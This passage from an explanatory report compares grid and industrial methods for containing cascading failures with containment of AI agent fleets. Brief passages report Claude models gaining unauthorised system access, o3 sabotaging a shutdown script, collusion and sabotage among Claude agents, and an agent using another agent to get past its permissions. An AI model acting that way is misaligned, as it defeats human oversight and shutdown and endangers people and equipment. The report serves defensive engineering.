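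Testers also need to know what correct behaviour is. *FLARE* (2026) points out that agent systems often have no single written specification, because the requirements are scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files. This is less of a problem for physical equipment, where an operator can at least state that two valves must never be open together or that an ambulance route must stay clear.

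Repairs based on such tests can work. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) tested groups of coding agents with reworded tasks that kept their meaning. After a repair, the number of failures on one benchmark fell by between 31.2% and 85.7%. Groups of language-model agents may also tolerate faulty members better than groups of traditional agents do, as *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found in its tests.

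None of these results gives the probability of a failure in an ordinary year. Fault injection shows how often a fault leads to failure once it occurs, but an operator also needs to know how often the fault occurs. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists long-term records of failures among the things the field still lacks.

### Calculating the risk from one agent to another

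For simple agents, mathematics can replace some of the trials. In *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) consider a team that has to agree on a meeting time. Each agent keeps adjusting its proposed time towards the others', but it receives their proposals after a delay, and random disturbances shift its own. An agent fails if its time ends up too far from the group's average.

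Unlike a branching model, which counts failures, this one calculates how one agent's deviation changes the risk for another. Suppose each agent's deviation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute, and a deviation of more than two minutes counts as failure. Any one agent then has a 4.6% chance of failing. If two agents' deviations have a correlation of 0.6 and the first is three minutes late, the second will on average be

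0.6 × 3 = 1.8 minutes late

with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 minutes. Its chance of failing rises to about 40%. Liu and colleagues derive the correlations from the network's links, the delay and the size of the disturbances, and give a quick way to update the risks as more agents fail.

The model also shows that more communication can do harm. The team can settle on a time only if

τ < π / (2λₙ)

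where τ is the delay and λₙ is a number that grows with the density and strength of the links (the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix). If every agent responds to every other at a rate of one per second, λₙ equals the number of agents. Ten agents can then tolerate a delay of 0.157 seconds, but 100 can tolerate only 0.016. With a longer delay, each agent reacts to outdated proposals and overcorrects, and the swings grow.

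Liu and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the risk for a given delay, however the devices are linked. A designer can use it to rule out a safety target that no network could meet. These results suit drones or warehouse robots that adjust a speed or position by a fixed formula. Language-model agents do not respond in proportion to a difference, and their errors need not follow a bell curve. An operator would therefore have to estimate the correlations from trials of the whole fleet, including rare events.

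## Containing a failure, and which methods carry over to AI agents

Testing will not catch every failure, so operators also need ways to limit the damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown with the agents' access. Anthropic now routinely gives its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

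The damage a failure does depends largely on how long it runs. Suppose an agent sends a wrong switching command every five seconds, and operators need two minutes to notice and one more to stop it. The agent sends 36 wrong commands in that time, and 100 agents with the same fault send 3,600. Thapa and colleagues make the time from detection to containment one of five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. They also recommend "bounded deployment", which limits an agent's authority, its connections and the harm it can do. Engineers already use seven methods with similar aims in device networks.

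### Grading protection

Engineers grade protection, which means they set relays so that the device nearest a fault disconnects first. Suppose a power line runs from a substation through three sections, each with a breaker at its start. The farthest breaker waits 0.1 seconds, the middle one 0.4 and the one at the substation 0.7. A short circuit in the farthest section draws a large current through all three breakers. The farthest one opens after 0.1 seconds, the current falls, and the other two reset. If the farthest breaker sticks, the middle one opens at 0.4 seconds and more customers lose power. The drawback is that a fault close to the substation, where the current is largest, lasts 0.7 seconds.

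On long transmission lines, relays estimate the distance to a fault by dividing voltage by current. A low ratio indicates a short circuit nearby. Many relays act immediately on faults along most of their own line and, as a backup, act on faults beyond it after a second or so. In the blackout of 14 August 2003, a backup relay in Ohio tripped a line that had no fault. The line's voltage was low and its current very high, so the ratio looked like that of a distant short circuit. If voltage falls by 20% while current doubles, for example, the ratio drops to 40% of its earlier value. This was the fourth line to disconnect in Ohio, and its loss started the uncontrolled cascade.

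Grading therefore relies on a measurement that shows where the fault is, and agents have no equivalent of fault current. An agent's mistake may look like an established fact after a single handover, so the first sign of trouble can appear far from its source. Reid and colleagues recommend checking each handover, either with fixed rules such as permitted ranges or with a second model that flags implausible results.

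The fixed rules are closest to a graded relay, especially when they run in the equipment itself. A valve controller can refuse any command that would push the pressure above a limit, no matter which agent sends it or why. As a backup, a slower check could pause a group of agents, and an even slower one could pause the whole fleet.

Backup checks also have to be independent of one another. Two monitors that run on the same model may both miss the same dangerous command, just as voting agents with a shared flaw can all be wrong.

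*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used layered checks on a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. This shows that checking every action is practical at that scale, at least for mathematical work.

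An operator could test graded checks by inserting a wrong result into one agent's output, then recording which check stops the error and how many agents have used it by then. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of fault injection, but graded stops for a whole fleet are still a proposal.

### Load shedding and islands

Load-shedding relays usually work in steps to avoid disconnecting more customers than necessary. They might cut off 5% of demand at 49.0 hertz and another 5% for each further drop of 0.2 hertz. If the grid has lost 12% of its supply, three steps are enough, and frequency starts to recover from about 48.6 hertz. Operators can also split a grid into islands, ideally along lines that carry little power, so that each island has roughly the generation it needs.

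On 4 November 2006, overloaded lines in Germany disconnected one after another and split the continental European grid into three parts, which nobody had planned. The western part was short of about 9 gigawatts, and its frequency fell to around 49 hertz. Relays disconnected about 17 gigawatts of demand, partly because many small generators had also dropped out. More than 15 million households lost power, but the grid did not collapse, and operators rejoined the three parts within 38 minutes.

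Load shedding also ran in Iberia in 2025 but could not stop a collapse driven by rising voltage. The method works only if its trigger reflects the actual problem and its response reduces that problem. ENTSO-E's panel recommends updating grid defence plans to account for fast voltage changes.

For AI agents, load shedding suits cases where shared services, or the people supervising the agents, can become overloaded. Suppose agents send 240 requests an hour to five reviewers who can each judge 30. The reviewers can handle only 150, so they either fall behind or start approving requests without reading them. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer. If requests exceeded that limit, the system would slow the agents down, pause those with low-priority work or call in more reviewers. Low-risk actions that are easy to reverse could skip human review.

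The kind of load an operator sheds matters as much as the amount. A robotaxi fleet that pauses cars in traffic reduces the load on its support staff but blocks the road, much as disconnecting customers in Spain raised the voltage. Refusing new trips reduces the load without leaving cars in junctions, but only if the operator does it early enough.

Cloud engineers have plenty of experience shedding load, but limits on reviewers' workload are mostly a recommendation. Reid and colleagues sensibly propose testing reviewers by slipping known errors into the stream of requests and comparing how many they catch under normal pressure with how many they catch when they have enough time.

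Anthropic's mathematics project offers some direct evidence for islands. When up to 100 agents shared one machine, they used up its memory, disk space or processing power. Martin reports that Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs for this reason. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent had its own small virtual machine, so one agent could not take memory from the others. The separation was incomplete because all the agents still used the same database, code repository and gateway. A fleet of delivery robots with separate computers but one map server would have the same weakness.

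### Zones

Operators can also limit failures by controlling which devices communicate. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a network into zones, which group equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are controlled connections between zones. A bottling plant might have separate zones for its offices, filling machines and safety system. Office staff could read production figures from a server between the office and machine zones, but no office computer could send a command to a filling machine. The machines would then keep running if a virus infected the office computers.

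Investigators found that the turbine stoppage in Poland in December 2025 happened partly because a mobile network lacked such boundaries. At Browns Ferry, the owner added firewalls after the pump controllers froze.

Zones contain a failure only if every route between them runs through a controlled conduit. Failures can also spread through physical conditions that a firewall cannot block, such as a change in voltage, a crowded street or a rise in room temperature.

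*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, applies zones to AI. It recommends that a plant push data out to an AI system instead of giving the system permanent access to the control network. For example, a pump could send its vibration readings to a model that predicts when the pump will need repair. A wrong prediction doesn't affect the pump unless a technician acts on it.

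This arrangement works well for agents that advise, but an agent that operates equipment must be able to send it commands. The agent's conduit should therefore accept only listed commands within set ranges. CISA also advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

Agents are also more likely than ordinary devices to find a gap in a boundary. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company had misconfigured a test environment, which let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' behaviour, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models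 were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often this would happen in normal use. But a PLC behind the same faulty boundary would not have looked for a way out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* similarly warns that an agent might continue where a person or conventional software would stop.

An agent can also get round a boundary by asking another agent for help. Suppose a scheduling agent has no permission to open a valve, but a maintenance agent does. If the maintenance agent treats the scheduler's request as an authorised instruction, it opens the valve, and neither agent has made a forbidden connection. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at each privileged action and narrowing permissions at each step of delegation.

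In the mathematics project, the agents had no internet access and could reach the shared services only through the gateway. They still finished the proof, so agents can do useful work within strict boundaries. A harder test would give agents a goal they could achieve only by leaving their zone, and record every route they tried.

### Rate limits, backoff and circuit breakers

A common type of rate limit gives each client an allowance that refills steadily. If the allowance holds up to b requests and refills at r requests per second, the client can send at most b + rt requests in t seconds. With an allowance of 20 that refills at two per second, a client can send at most 140 requests in a minute.

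Backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure, often by doubling the pause. A client that waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds between attempts makes six attempts in the first minute, while one that tries every second makes about 60. A software circuit breaker stops sending requests to a service after a set number of failures. After a pause, it lets a trial request through and resumes normal traffic if that request succeeds.

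Amazon's engineers cleared the backlog of server leases in October 2025 by holding back new requests and restarting some machines.

Such limits must count everything that adds to the load, and backoff works only if clients wait. An agent whose request is refused might reword it, switch to another tool or start sub-agents. If each agent may send ten requests a minute, one agent and its 20 sub-agents may send 210. The operator should therefore set the limit for the whole task or for the person or company behind it. Reid and colleagues recommend ceilings on the number of sub-agents running at once, on their requests and on the resources they use. With such a ceiling, the retry calculation for an overloaded server applies to agents as well as to routers.

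These methods feature prominently in security guidance for agents. *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists cascading failures as its eighth entry. The security company Aikido summarises the recommended measures as isolation boundaries, rate limits, circuit breakers and testing multi-step plans before deployment.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates the entry with a hypothetical case. An agent that watches a company's network mistakes harmless traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and start shutting systems down, which causes an outage.

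A circuit breaker that counts failed requests would not help here, because every request succeeds. Zhou and colleagues found in fault-injection trials that messages between agents can also fail without producing an error. A limit on the harmful action itself would be more useful. For example, agents might be allowed to isolate two machines every ten minutes and need a person's approval for more. Amazon has promised a similar limit for the health checks that removed working servers in October 2025. The limit should not cover conventional protection devices, which may have to disconnect many things at once in a real emergency.

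Adversa AI, a security company, argues that circuit breakers and human operators contain errors in traditional software, but that agents form new links while running and act too fast for people to intervene. The new links are a problem because a breaker on one link can't stop errors from spreading through another that an agent has just created. Speed is a reason to use more automatic limits, since a program can refuse requests as fast as an agent can send them.

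In the documentation for one of its toolkits, Microsoft rates the coverage of cascading failures as "Full" because the toolkit has a circuit breaker and a rate limiter. The rating only shows that the toolkit has these controls. To find out whether they contain a cascade, a tester would have to start one on purpose and count the agents it reaches with and without the controls.

### Random delays

Rate limits reduce the number of actions, while random delays only spread them out. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require new home car chargers in Britain to apply a random delay of up to 600 seconds by default, and to support delays of up to 1,800 seconds. The charger picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second, and the maximum can be changed remotely.

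Suppose 100,000 drivers set their 7-kilowatt chargers to start at midnight, when electricity gets cheaper. Without a delay, demand rises by 700 megawatts at once. On the 30-gigawatt example grid, frequency would start to fall at about 0.15 hertz a second. With random delays of up to ten minutes, about 167 chargers start each second, so demand grows by 1.2 megawatts a second, which power stations can easily match.

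However, the delay does not lower the peak. By ten past twelve, all 100,000 cars are charging and demand is 700 megawatts higher, the same increase as without the rule. The same regulations address the daily peak separately, with default charging hours that avoid weekday mornings and evenings unless the owner chooses otherwise.

According to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, by the British charger maker myenergi, chargers that provide demand-response services are exempt from the ten-minute delay. In these services, a company adjusts many customers' charging to help the grid, and a quick response is part of their value. But these chargers are also the most likely to receive the same command at the same moment, so the company sending it has to stagger their responses itself. The maximum delay can also be changed remotely, so a mistake or an attacker could remove the delay from many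 chargers. The regulations took effect on 30 June 2022, but their security requirements did not take effect until 30 December, according to the guidance on the regulations (2022).

The British rule shows that a government considered the method practical, but it doesn't show that the delays have prevented a disturbance. Better evidence comes from computing. In 2015, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, simulated 100 clients competing to update the same record. Adding randomness to how long they waited before retrying cut the total number of requests by more than half.

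Random delays work only when the actions can wait and the clients choose their delays independently. Some physical actions, such as braking, cannot be delayed. The method carries over well to AI agents, because ordinary software can add the delay after an agent has decided what to do. The agent should not choose the delay itself, since language models asked for a random number tend to favour a few numbers.

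A delay also has to match the length of the activity. In the earlier example, 1,000 home agents all charged cars during the cheapest hour. Delays of up to ten minutes would still leave all the cars charging together for 50 minutes. Spreading the charging over the whole night would need delays of hours, or prices that differ between homes. This is easy to test in simulation by sending all the agents the same price signal and counting how many act in each minute.

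### Staged updates and rollback

In a staged update, the operator installs a new version on a few devices and watches them before moving on to larger groups. If something goes wrong, the operator restores the old version, which engineers call a rollback.

Staged rollout works only if faults appear before the next stage begins and devices can still return to the old version. CrowdStrike released its faulty rules in July 2024 without stages, and withdrawing them did not repair the computers that had already crashed.

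The first condition holds less reliably for networks than for single devices, because some faults appear only when most of the fleet has the update. In the earlier queue example, 800 robotaxis each requested help every 40 minutes on an ordinary evening, and staff could answer 60 requests a minute. Suppose an update makes each car request help every 10 minutes instead.

| Share of cars with the update | Requests a minute | Result |
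|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | No queue |
| 10% | 26 | No queue |
| 50% | 50 | No queue |
| 100% | 80 | The queue grows |

An operator who counts requests per car would notice at the first stage, 10%, that they had quadrupled, and could work out what would happen to the full fleet. Watching only for delays would reveal nothing wrong at 10% or 50%, because the queue begins only when two-thirds of the cars have the update. Operators who update agents in stages should therefore measure how much each agent uses of every shared resource, as well as whether it completes its task.

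Even this would miss a fault that only a rare event triggers. A car that mishandles dark traffic signals will behave normally until the next blackout, so the operator should also test each new version in simulated emergencies. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test systems, then using more realistic ones that include real hardware, and only then moving to production.

Groups can also behave differently from their members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It warns that quirks harmless in one agent might add up to unwanted results across many. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents together, starting with a small number that are allowed few actions and adding more as confidence grows.

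Rollback is harder for agents than for most devices, because the model is only part of what determines their behaviour. If an operator restores the old model, it may continue from memories and instructions that the new one wrote. The operator therefore needs saved copies of the earlier memories and instructions, and the supplier has to keep the old model available. Reid and colleagues suggest checkpoints to which long tasks can return. Restoring an agent's memory does not close a valve it has opened or recover the water that escaped, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand.

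### Safe states and stop commands

An emergency stop on an industrial machine can cut the power immediately or bring the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. A controlled halt is better for equipment such as a heavy saw blade, which needs its motor to slow it down. Many devices also have a watchdog, a timer that puts the device into its safe state if the timer does not receive a regular signal that all is well.

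On 9 August 2019, Britain lost several power sources within seconds and grid frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. Dozens of electric trains around London shut down to protect their electronics. Drivers could restart some of them, but trains with a newer software version locked themselves and needed a technician. The stopped trains blocked lines into London and contributed to delays that lasted for hours after the grid recovered.

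Each train was in the safe state its software prescribed. A safe state works for a whole fleet only if it stays safe when many devices enter it at once and they can leave it without waiting for scarce help. Robotaxis that stopped in traffic in San Francisco and Wuhan also didn't meet this condition.

A stop command for agents must also reach everything they have started. If an operator stops a lead agent that has launched 20 helpers, the helpers may continue without supervision. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass from each agent to those it has started. As a backup, every agent should have a time limit after which it stops by itself, and the platform should cap how many agents can run.

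The agent also should not carry out its own shutdown. In tests Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The model is old and the test involved no machinery, but the result shows that a text instruction does not reliably stop a model. A control outside the model can cut the agent's credentials or its connection to the equipment whatever the model does.

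Once the agent has stopped, something else has to run the equipment. CISA recommends falling back to conventional automation or manual control, and setting thresholds in advance for when to switch. It also says language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial systems. Keeping them out of these decisions is sensible because the safe state then depends on a simple device that engineers can check.

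Manual control is a weaker fallback for a large fleet than for a small one. If one operator can run ten pumps by hand, two operators can run only 20 of 100, so the other 80 need an automatic fallback. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, so the operators need regular drills.

A fleet-wide stop command can cause a common-cause failure. If an operator orders 800 robotaxis to halt immediately, some will halt in junctions and on tram tracks. A better command would have each car refuse new trips, finish crossing, pull over, and cut its power only once it is out of the way. The operator could also stop one district at a time. Operators may still need to stop an agent immediately if it is about to cause serious harm, so a fleet needs both commands and clear rules for using each.

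A watchdog can cause the same problem without anyone sending a command. If every car stops after losing contact with the server for ten seconds, an 11-second server failure stops the whole fleet. A longer limit avoids that but lets a faulty car run for longer. Local rules can avoid this tradeoff, for instance by letting a car with working sensors continue to a safe place while refusing new trips.

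Operators can test all this with drills that stop a few vehicles at first and then a larger group, because stopping one vehicle at a time doesn't show whether the stop command is safe for a fleet. They should record how long the vehicles take to stop, how many block the way and how many need a technician to restart.

### The seven methods compared

The verdicts below apply to agents that act in the physical world. The last column distinguishes evidence about device and computer networks from evidence about agents.

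| Method | Condition it relies on | Verdict for agents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded protection | A measurement locates the fault, and backups are independent | Use fixed limits in the equipment; grading is unreliable for errors in messages | Strong on grids; layered checks used in one large agent project; graded fleet stops are a proposal |
| Load shedding and islands | The trigger reflects the problem, and removing load reduces it | Carries over to shared services and reviewers; refuse new work before pausing vehicles | Strong for grids and cloud services; some evidence for separate machines; limits on reviewers' load are mostly a proposal |
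| Zones | Every route between zones is under control | Carries over with narrower permissions and checks on delegated requests | Long industrial use; one large agent project and three incidents at a faulty boundary |
| Rate limits, backoff and circuit breakers | The limit covers all attempts, and refused clients wait | Rate limits carry over well if set per task or owner; breakers miss errors that look like success | Strong for computer networks; built for agents, with little published testing against cascades |
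| Random delays | The action can wait, and delays are independent | Carries over well if ordinary software picks the delay | Supported by calculation and simulation; no direct evidence for agents |
| Staged updates and rollback | Faults appear early, and the old state can be restored | Carries over in part; measure load per agent and test rare events | Strong for faults in single devices; weak for faults that need a large group |
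| Safe states and stop commands | Stopping is safe for many at once, and restarting is easy | Carries over only with stops outside the model and a plan for the whole fleet | Strong for single machines; several fleet failures; published fleet drills are lacking |
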